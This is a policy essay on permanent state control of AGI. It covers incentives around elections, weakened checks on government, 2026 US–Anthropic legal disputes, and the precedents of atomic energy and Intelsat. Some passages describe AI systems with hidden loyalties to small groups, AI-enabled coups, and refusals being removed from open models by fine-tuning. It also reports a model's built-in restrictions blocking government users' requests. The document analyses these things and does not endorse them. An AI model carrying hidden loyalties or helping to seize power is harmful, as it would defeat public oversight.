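If voters can always replace the officials in charge, each party can expect an average of 5 from every later term. Each term counts for 20% less than the one before, so the later terms add up to 20 (4 + 3.2 + 2.56 and so on). The winner of today's election also gets 10 now, so it has 30 and the loser has 20. If the winner keeps control of AGI forever, it gets 50 (10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on) and the loser gets nothing.

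Now suppose the loser can start a fight that reduces its payoff by 10 and gives it an even chance of permanent control. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15. The loser will accept defeat if it can expect 20 from waiting, but will fight if it can expect nothing. The last row of the table adds legal limits on how the winner may use AGI, so that each term is worth 6 to the winner and 4 to the loser.

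| Arrangement | Winner gets | Loser gets | Value of winning | Does the loser prefer to fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can replace the officials | 30 | 20 | 10 | No |
| The winner keeps AGI forever | 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Voters can replace the officials, and the law limits them | 26 | 24 | 2 | No |

Reversible control makes AGI a prize at every election, so former owners, contractors and donors would have reason to spend heavily each time. Irreversible control puts the same total at stake in a single vote, which gives the losing side the most reason to refuse the result. The totals in the first two rows are equal because a prize of 10 at this election and every later one, discounted in the same way, also adds up to 50.

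A permanent ban on private ownership wouldn't have this effect if voters could still replace the officials who ran the state's AGI. Parties would compete over who ran it, but nobody could gain the right to own it privately.

The party in office can also be tempted to fight. Just before an election, continuing with democracy is worth 25 to it, halfway between 30 and 20. If cancelling the election leads to a fight that lowers its payoff by 10, it does better by cancelling whenever its chance of winning the fight is above 70%, since 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25. A steward with a decisive capability could easily have a higher chance. The first row of the table then turns into the second, and voters may learn that an election was the last only after it is over.

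Przeworski sees a similar difficulty in current politics. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski*, he said that people who resist an elected government early can look undemocratic themselves, and that by the time the danger is obvious the government may be too strong. He thinks the stakes of elections have risen in recent years and that American democracy is in danger, although he sees no worldwide crisis. He points out that governments in Poland and Hungary tried to entrench themselves and still lost elections.

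Democracies can lower the stakes of any one election by spreading power over several. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, so from January 2027 they will lead the committees that oversee President Donald Trump's executive branch, including its dealings with AI companies. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If Trump's officials already had irreversible control of an AGI, the new committees could question them about it but couldn't take it away.

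## How permanent control could weaken the checks on the state

A congressional committee can question officials about an AGI project only if it knows what to ask, and it can stop them only if they still need something from Congress. Most checks on a government similarly depend on people outside it who know what officials are doing, or who have money, labour or force that officials need. A state that permanently controlled AGI might need much less from these people, so the checks in its constitution could stop working even if the text stayed the same.

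### Rivals who can expose abuse

Several companies now train frontier models, and each employs people who can judge whether another company's claims are true. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a centralized project would remove this check. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to recognise malpractice, and no Western competitor would gain from exposing it. The project would also be under less pressure to show that its systems served the public rather than the people who built them.

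Employees of AI developers can now publicly support another developer in a dispute with the government. When Anthropic sued the Department of War, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the list of lawyers in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In a centralized project, many of them would probably work alongside former Anthropic employees, under security clearances, for the government they wanted to criticize.

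Hadshar and Davidson add that fewer AGI projects would mean closer ties between each project and the government, partly because the president has limited time to divide among them. They also expect a single project to give the public less access to advanced AI, since it wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. A newspaper or court using an old model would find it hard to check officials who had the newest one.

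A merger would change less if the industry would be concentrated anyway. There might be only three or four companies without a merger, and one of them might pull far ahead. A single project would also end the race between western labs, which can push them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be small, because regulation could slow the race and companies also compete to look responsible. Foreign labs and downloadable models would keep some expertise outside the project, unless the state banned private work on models nearly as capable as its own.

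### A state that needs fewer people

Governments have to listen to their citizens partly because they need their work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or share power with them, because its income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect AGI to weaken this incentive much more widely, for companies as well as states, because AI could do most of the work.

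In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If a government gets 84% of its revenue from such taxes, a mass strike that cuts them by a quarter would reduce its total revenue by 21%. If income from AI lowered these taxes' share of revenue to 10%, the same strike would reduce the total by only 2.5%. If AI also kept hospitals and trains running, strikers would lose the power to disrupt those services.

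Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that checks on the state could weaken without anyone planning it. People influence the state by voting, but also indirectly, because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An agency might replace its staff with AI to save money, and a treasury might come to rely on AI profits because they grow faster than wages. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would leave officials with less to lose by ignoring the public. Elections might continue for years after most voters had lost any other way to put pressure on the government.

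Even without state control, a government could stop depending on workers by taxing private AI companies heavily, but it would then depend on the companies. Their owners would gain great influence over an elected government, which is what supporters of nationalization fear. Permanent state control would remove the owners' influence, but it wouldn't restore the influence that workers had lost.

Norway, which Drago and Laine discuss, is an obvious exception to the comparison with oil. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it stayed democratic after oil made it rich. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy elsewhere. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil had helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much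 longer period and found no such effect.

A public dividend could protect people's incomes but wouldn't restore this influence. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's oil dividend, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he could. Alaskans could still vote him out, but they had no oil revenue of their own to withhold from the state.

Supporters of state control can reply that American democracy survived the railways, nuclear weapons and mass surveillance, and Aschenbrenner trusts its old institutions for much the same reason. That record is impressive, but many people ran those technologies, and the government still needed everyone else. Nuclear weapons made the United States far stronger against foreign enemies, but taxpayers had to pay for them, soldiers had to guard them, and they were no help in breaking a strike. The record is a much better guide to AGI if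 AGI needs many human workers for a long time.

### What courts and legislators can't see

An AGI project would need strict secrecy to protect its model weights, but judges and legislators can't check work that is hidden from them. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted its claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

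Congress has sometimes uncovered abuses that the courts never saw. From 1945, American intelligence agencies collected copies of international telegrams with the help of the telegraph companies. The programme ended in 1975, while a Senate committee was investigating the agencies. Oversight eventually worked, but it took thirty years, and an abusive steward with AGI might become impossible to remove in far less time.

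The government's current process for reviewing AI models is also secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration declined to publish the voluntary framework it had reportedly finished by August 2026. Several senators wrote to ask for information. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Adam Conner wrote both articles, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

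Some secrecy about tests is reasonable, since a company that knew all the questions could prepare a model for them. But a general account of which models the government reviews, and who decides, would hardly help a spy steal a model.

A private AGI developer might tell Congress even less than a public agency would. The state can give legislators, judges and auditors security clearances, but that only helps if the officials in charge show them the important files. Those officials may also control the AI systems that search and summarize the files.

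### Favours and punishments

Adam Thierer argues that government control would politicize AI and encourage cronyism, with officials rewarding the firms that have the best political connections. People outside government can criticize it more freely when they don't need its permission to earn a living. If hospitals, banks and newspapers all got their AGI from one public supplier, each would have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who ran it.

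The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gives a similar warning about regulation: a point of control created with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration. It would rather have labs voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a few weeks before release. The warning matters most for permanent control, because many administrations would inherit that control over several decades.

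The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with free-market groups, shares this concern. It imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to new models before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank is a strong critic of President Trump. Still, the public would have trouble detecting either abuse if the government never published its rules or its list of trusted users.

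State ownership of an important service doesn't always lead to favouritism. Public water companies generally supply customers whatever their politics, and the law could require an AGI agency to serve everyone on equal terms. But this duty would be harder to enforce for AGI than for water. A household notices immediately when its tap runs dry, whereas a newspaper might never learn that a rival had received a better model, or that its own had become slightly less helpful with stories about the government.

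Cronyism may also be worse when the state has partial control than when it owns everything. A private developer that needs an official's approval can profit from winning the official's favor, whereas a public agency has no shareholders to enrich. The agency still has jobs and contracts to give away, which Hart and colleagues identified as a reason for politicians to keep too much in public hands. Thierer's argument therefore applies to partial control as much as to nationalization.

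### Systems loyal to a few officials

During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did that unit's work, whether they refused would depend on their training.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AI systems that openly obey particular leaders instead of the law, and about systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. They also warn that a small group could gain exclusive access to capabilities that help it take power. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, independent audits of the systems' loyalties, and shared access to the strongest capabilities.

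A centralized project makes some of this harder to prevent. Hadshar and Davidson think that it could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and that fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty. Permanent control would add to the danger because the same institution would train each new generation of systems, probably with help from the previous one. A flaw or hidden loyalty that nobody noticed could pass from one generation to the next.

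Private control has the same weakness. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that a privately developed AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governance structure. An executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once AGI existed. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society, would be in charge.

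MacAskill thinks a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world. The company's government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too strong. A government-led project has no comparable domestic authority above it. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, but that would become harder as the project grew stronger.

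MacAskill writes that after a sufficiently large intelligence explosion, the leading project might give power back, for example by releasing its models or handing the weights to political leaders. But that would be the project's own choice. His scenario assumes that AI systems reliably do what their developers want and that one project gets far ahead of everyone else. He considers such an explosion fairly likely but doesn't claim to know how fast or concentrated it would be.

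Despite this danger, MacAskill leans towards a government-led project, because democratic government is the best way of handling political power that anyone has tried. He would rather have several democracies run it together than the United States alone, because if one became more authoritarian, the others could still oppose it. His argument therefore supports public control but counts against leaving one government permanently in charge.

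### The disputes with Anthropic in 2026

The US government's conflict with Anthropic gives some evidence about how the checks work while state control is partial. On 27 February 2026 President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out a few days later that neither message cited any legal authority.

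Formal letters followed on 3 March. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 9 March Anthropic sued in two federal courts. It needed both because the department had relied on separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

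In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing the government's position in their contract negotiations, and that no credible security threat justified the designation, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. She held that the retaliation punished protected speech, and she barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

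The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information system to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into its Claude models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

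In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the precedent troubling because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

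The disputed restrictions were a check on the state because they limited the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The appeals court let the department treat them as a security risk. Its ruling covers only the department's purchases and its contractors' work, so Anthropic could still sell Claude with those limits to other customers. If the state ran the developer, no outside supplier could insist on those limits. Thompson would consider that an improvement, because voters never chose Anthropic's executives to set military policy.

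On 12 June the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it removed both models from public access altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. An Amazon report about a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted it, and the government had done no formal testing and had not agreed on a threshold for what was too dangerous. The models returned on 1 July.

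The export controls came ten days after the June executive order that rejected licensing. Just Security argued that month that courts would immediately block any licensing scheme without support from a statute. But the administration could act without a formal scheme by using existing export powers against one company and making an informal request to another. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, so the courts had no licensing order to strike down. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

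| Restriction | Began | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation that Anthropic challenged in California | 3 March | Judge ruled it unlawful, 27 August | 177 |
| Designation that Anthropic challenged in Washington | 3 March | Appeals court upheld it, 25 September | 206 |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | 12 June | Models returned, 1 July | 19 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Administration reportedly approved a broad launch, 8 July | 12 |

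The courts were willing to examine a president's claims about national security, and one of them rejected those claims, but they were slow. They did have faster tools, and the California judge had used one to block the wider government ban by 8 April. That day, the appeals court refused to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If automated research produced a decade of progress in a year, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could, nearly five years' worth of progress would occur during a 177-day case.

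Anthropic could also fight because it was a separate company, with its own lawyers, income and customers. If the state had owned it, the managers who objected would have been public employees, and the president could probably have dismissed them. Ordinary citizens might not have been able to sue in their place. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups suing couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. People who suspected a secret AGI project of spying on them could easily have the same problem.

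Officials in 2026 also had practical reasons to respect the courts. They depended on private labs for their best AI, on Congress for money and on thousands of people to carry out their orders. Their good conduct under those conditions is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had a decisive AI capability.

Bad conduct now is also weak evidence, because the administration was improvising with laws that Congress had written for other purposes. A permanent public agency could have a published charter, a fixed budget and a clear appeals procedure. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Formal state control with those conditions could protect the public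 better than informal control that lacks them.

### Safeguards inside a single project

A government that created a centralized AGI project could build many checks into it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether governments should centralize AGI but describes how to reduce the risks if they do. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Before each major step, the technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe.

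One model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, who need Senate approval, and no more than three can come from the same party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI board stronger powers. The project could also have its own special inspector general.

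Staff would have protection as well. Any technical worker who suspected imminent danger could stop a training run, but extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Someone who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued their case before an expert panel. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when nobody fully understands the model's behaviour. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

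Most of these measures are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wider problem of concentrated power is beyond the scope of her proposals, but urges others to take it seriously. She does recommend planning how to respond to a coup by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Both would have to happen early. Soldiers can't stop a project that is already stronger than they are, and a shutdown needs someone with access to the data centre who is willing to carry it out.

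Hadshar and Davidson accept that a well-designed project could limit the concentration of power. It might have to publish its risk assessments, stay out of political lobbying and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But they argue that these safeguards are policies, which a government can reverse more easily than a company can escape its competitors. They ask what would concretely stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to an adequate answer.

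Recent American experience supports their concern. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that Trump could dismiss them again after giving notice. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board. A legal safeguard may therefore protect the public only while the president chooses to respect it or Congress and the courts can make him do so.

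Competition between the labs also depends partly on the government, because antitrust law discourages monopolies and the government hasn't forced the labs to merge. A president determined to end competition could do so gradually through contracts, export controls and control of computing power. But competition is harder to abolish quietly than an inspector's office, because the companies' customers, employees and investors would all notice and many would object.

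Hadshar and Davidson present their analysis as a rough research note and find it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. They could be wrong if only a single project could keep the weights safe, if regulation failed to slow a race between companies, or if someone designed much better safeguards. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks that risk is far higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

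They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They don't say how long a single project would last, which affects how much of the outside check could return. If the project ended after three years, many of its researchers would remember working for rival companies and could start new ones, but after forty years almost nobody in the field would have worked anywhere else.

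## What happened to two earlier monopolies: atomic energy and satellite communications

The United States has already given up much of a state monopoly over a dangerous technology, atomic energy. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the owner of all the country's nuclear fuel and set no end date. By mid-1973 private companies had to own the fuel in their power reactors. The government kept control of nuclear weapons throughout. Governments also jointly ran a satellite communications network, a less dangerous technology, from 1964 until they privatized it in 2001.

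### The law of 1946

After the war, politicians argued about who should take over the atomic project from the army. The May-Johnson bill would have kept military oversight, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. The debate was sometimes bitter, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. President Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

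In February 1946, Truman wrote to McMahon that the drawbacks of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce the crucial materials (Truman Library, 1946). He still wanted the benefits shared, and the previous October he had asked Congress to allow licences that would spread peacetime products widely and prevent private monopolies (Truman Library, 1945).

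The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and required it to compensate anyone who already held some. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb. Laboratories could receive material for research, but never enough for a weapon. Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. Private companies still did much of the work, because the Commission continued the army's practice of hiring corporations to run its plants and laboratories, as Buck (1983) explains in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*.

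Congress set no date for any of this to end, but it acknowledged in the Act's opening section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". This reasoning is close to the option-value argument, applied to a monopoly that was already in place.

Section 7(b) controlled how commercial use could begin. When the Commission thought a civilian use had become practical, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president then sent the report to Congress, and the Commission couldn't issue a licence until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving it. Adjournments of more than three days didn't count, so officials couldn't use a long recess to avoid scrutiny. Any licence would run for a fixed period, and the Commission could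 revoke it.

A similar rule for AGI would make it harder for officials to return a dangerous capability quietly. It would not stop officials who wanted to keep control for ever, because under the Act the 90 days began only after the Commission itself judged a use practical. The Act also barred licences for any activity that made fissionable material as a by-product. Almost every practical power reactor makes some plutonium, so private nuclear power needed a new law.

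### Private reactors, public fuel

For several years the Commission paid little attention to electricity. In September 1949 the US Air Force detected signs of the first Soviet atomic test. The hydrogen bomb and the Korean War followed, and weapons took most of the Commission's budget. Still, its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had publicly encouraged a partnership with industry as early as 1947, and the Commission let a few industry committees look at its secret work. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced a token amount of electricity.

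In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, which the 1946 Act largely prevented, and in February 1954 he asked Congress to change the law. By then, Buck writes, the United States had enough uranium for its military needs. Industry wanted access to the technology, and many members of Congress agreed. Supporters of public power objected that a few private companies would profit from research that taxpayers had paid for.

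The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licences of up to forty years, but Congress declared it "essential to the common defense and security" that the government keep title to all the fuel. Companies paid the Atomic Energy Commission to use it. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could take back the fuel and run the reactors itself, with compensation for the owners.

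One of the new law's checks worked badly. The Commission had to find in writing that a type of reactor had practical value before it could issue ordinary commercial licences for it. It never made that finding for power reactors. Instead, it licensed them under a section meant for research and demonstration, even after utilities began ordering large plants for commercial reasons. Plants licensed under that section also avoided the antitrust review that commercial licences required. Congress dropped the requirement for a finding in 1970. A law that lets officials overseeing AGI decide when a special regime has served its purpose could fail in the same way.

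### The end of compulsory public ownership

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it had contracted for a reactor at Oyster Creek. It was the first American utility to choose nuclear power on purely economic grounds, without government help. Around the same time, President Johnson cut enriched uranium production by a quarter and ordered four plutonium reactors shut down.

Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that compulsory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the law would meet the needs and desires of private enterprise. He thanked both parties in Congress for supporting it.

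The Act, *Public Law 88-489* (1964), deleted the sentence that had called public ownership essential ten years earlier. It also gave companies nearly nine years to prepare. After 1970 the Commission could supply fuel to power companies only by selling it, and after 30 June 1973 it could no longer lease them fuel they already had. Companies had some protection against being left with material they couldn't sell, because the Commission could agree to buy back unused fuel and guaranteed a price for plutonium that private reactors produced before 1971.

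When the government gave up ownership of the fuel, it kept the power to regulate it and gained broader legal power to take it back. The Act let the Commission requisition any of the fuel, with compensation, whenever it thought this necessary, whereas before it had needed a declared emergency.

| Law | Power reactors | Their fuel | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Government only | Government owns it | Government only |
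| 1954 | Private companies may own them under licence | Government owns it and charges for its use | Government only |
| 1964 | Private companies may own them under licence | Companies may own it, and must from mid-1973 | Government only |

Critics increasingly doubted that one agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress also abolished the Commission and divided its work between two new agencies. The ban on private nuclear weapons stayed in force and is now eighty years old, so excluding private owners didn't even require keeping the same agency in charge.

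A later return to private ownership went less well. The government had kept its enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and sold enrichment as a service. In 1998 it sold the corporation that ran them. The last of the old plants stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and the company went bankrupt the next year. For years afterwards, the United States had no large enrichment plant that it could use for military purposes. Outdated technology and cheap imports caused much of the decline, so private ownership may not have been the main cause. But the sale shows that a government can lose a capability it still needs even when no company acts against it.

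### Safe and dangerous activities

Like Congress, the State Department tried to separate civilian from military uses in 1946. That March it released *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee that commissioned it, and Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it. The report proposed an international authority, with no end date, that would own everything the consultants considered dangerous.

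The consultants considered an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, or turning them into a bomb. The authority would therefore run the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and weapons research. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and operate certain power reactors with fuel leased from the authority. The consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's plants and the other half from reactors run by countries and companies.

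They rejected a complete monopoly because it would be hard to live under, and resentment of it might weaken support for the necessary controls. They also thought that independent experts would keep the authority from becoming insular and too centralized. Their plan would also make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be an obvious warning. If others could mine it lawfully too, inspectors would struggle to prove that a mine was secretly supplying a weapons programme.

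The line was less secure than it looked because part of the safe category depended on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with a similar substance that made it much less useful in a weapon. Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department released a statement in which leading atomic scientists warned that denaturing alone couldn't provide adequate safety. A country could probably remove the added substance in one to three years if it had to build the plants first, or perhaps in only months if it already had them.

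The consultants had written that the line "will not stay fixed" and that the authority would have to keep re-examining it. They also asked how anyone could take an activity once considered safe out of national hands if new discoveries showed it was dangerous, a question they believed could be answered but didn't answer. A state that returned an AI model to a company would face the same problem if people later discovered that the model could help design a biological weapon.

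American law soon drew the line elsewhere. The consultants' safe power reactors would not have made new bomb material, but ordinary commercial reactors do. A large modern one produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, contained in highly radioactive used fuel. Congress accepted that risk in 1954 and relied on licences and inspections to control it.

Lilienthal's group also wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones. They thought that nation would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give others time to respond. Several governments could hold copies of an AGI's weights for the same reason. But each site would be another target for spies, and a government that seized a site and its computers could start using the model the same day.

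The plan never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, but it did not win the necessary Soviet support. Nobody knows whether the authority would have stayed within its limits, or whether its members would have agreed to redraw the line when they needed to.

### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies created Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, through interim agreements signed in 1964. The US government wanted a worldwide satellite network partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. The United States had 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below half, although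 important decisions also needed some allied support. In return for these favourable terms, it had to convene talks on a lasting arrangement.

It kept that promise. Talks opened in 1969, and the final agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. The agreement capped the American share of votes at 40% and required Comsat, the private American company that had managed the system, to hand over management by 1979. The strongest member lost much of its control through a procedure it had accepted in advance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an interim AGI project.

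But the United States had good reasons to cooperate. It needed other countries to build ground stations or allow American companies to build them. Its armed forces had separate satellites, so losing votes in Intelsat didn't weaken them. A government that already had a decisive AI capability might need its partners much less. William MacAskill nevertheless draws heavily on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

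Competition eventually ended public ownership of Intelsat. It faced national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The United States also had less reason to support it after the Cold War. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatized. Member governments approved privatization that November, and Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

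The governments kept a smaller public body, now called ITSO. According to ITSO's *About us*, it still checks that the network's private owner covers the whole world and serves customers without discrimination. That owner has been the satellite company SES since July 2025. The member states also kept some control over certain orbital positions and radio frequencies. If the owner misuses those frequencies or declares bankruptcy, governments may authorize a company to use them only if it accepts the same public duties. A state could similarly return an AI company but keep something the company depends on, such as a share of its computing power.

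### Why uranium is a poor model for software

Congress could separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons because they need different materials. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is usually 3–5% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, while a typical uranium bomb needs about 90%. A company that owns the fuel can't make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant. An AI model has no comparable barrier between civilian and military use. Engineers can use a model to find and repair flaws in a hospital's software, and soldiers can use the same model to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's.

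Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a little like denaturing but much easier to reverse. People have repeatedly removed these refusals from downloadable models with a short period of extra training, whereas reversing denaturing would require an enrichment plant.

The leasing of nuclear fuel, which began in 1954, is therefore a better precedent for AI than the sales that replaced it. It resembles the arrangement in which the state keeps a model's weights and companies pay to use the model. Someone would still have to decide which uses to allow, because nothing physical would separate civilian uses from the rest.

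Fissile material is also much easier to track than software. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it. Tracking still sometimes fails. In 1965 American officials could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and they never fully explained the loss. But they knew that uranium was missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. Hastings-Woodhouse lists the theft of weights among the crises that a centralized AGI project should plan for in detail.

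Bomb designs were the atomic secrets most like model weights, and the government failed to keep them secret. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for passing on secret data with intent to harm the country. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years. A shortage of advanced AI chips could similarly slow someone who stole model weights. But private companies own huge numbers of these chips, whereas in 1946 the American government already held nearly all of the country's bomb material.

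That difference also matters for a return to private hands. The government built the atomic industry itself, so there were no former owners to reclaim it. The companies that pressed for change in 1954 wanted to enter a new business. Investors in an AI company that the state had taken over would want their property back, as the railroads' owners did after the First World War.

### Officials who had little reason to refuse

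Both cases show that a monopoly with no end date can still end. The atomic case also shows that part of a monopoly can be ended without returning its most dangerous part. Congress changed the law by ordinary votes, although it had called public ownership essential ten years earlier. Two well-documented cases are too few to show how often state control ends when it should, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac remained under state control long after their "time out" began.

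It is also hard to know how much the legal safeguards contributed. In both cases, governments gave up control after the technology became commercially useful. By then, Intelsat had strong competitors and the Soviet Union had ended the American atomic monopoly. Officials might have made similar choices without section 7(b) or a duty to renegotiate. A government would face much less pressure to share an AGI that stayed far ahead of every rival.

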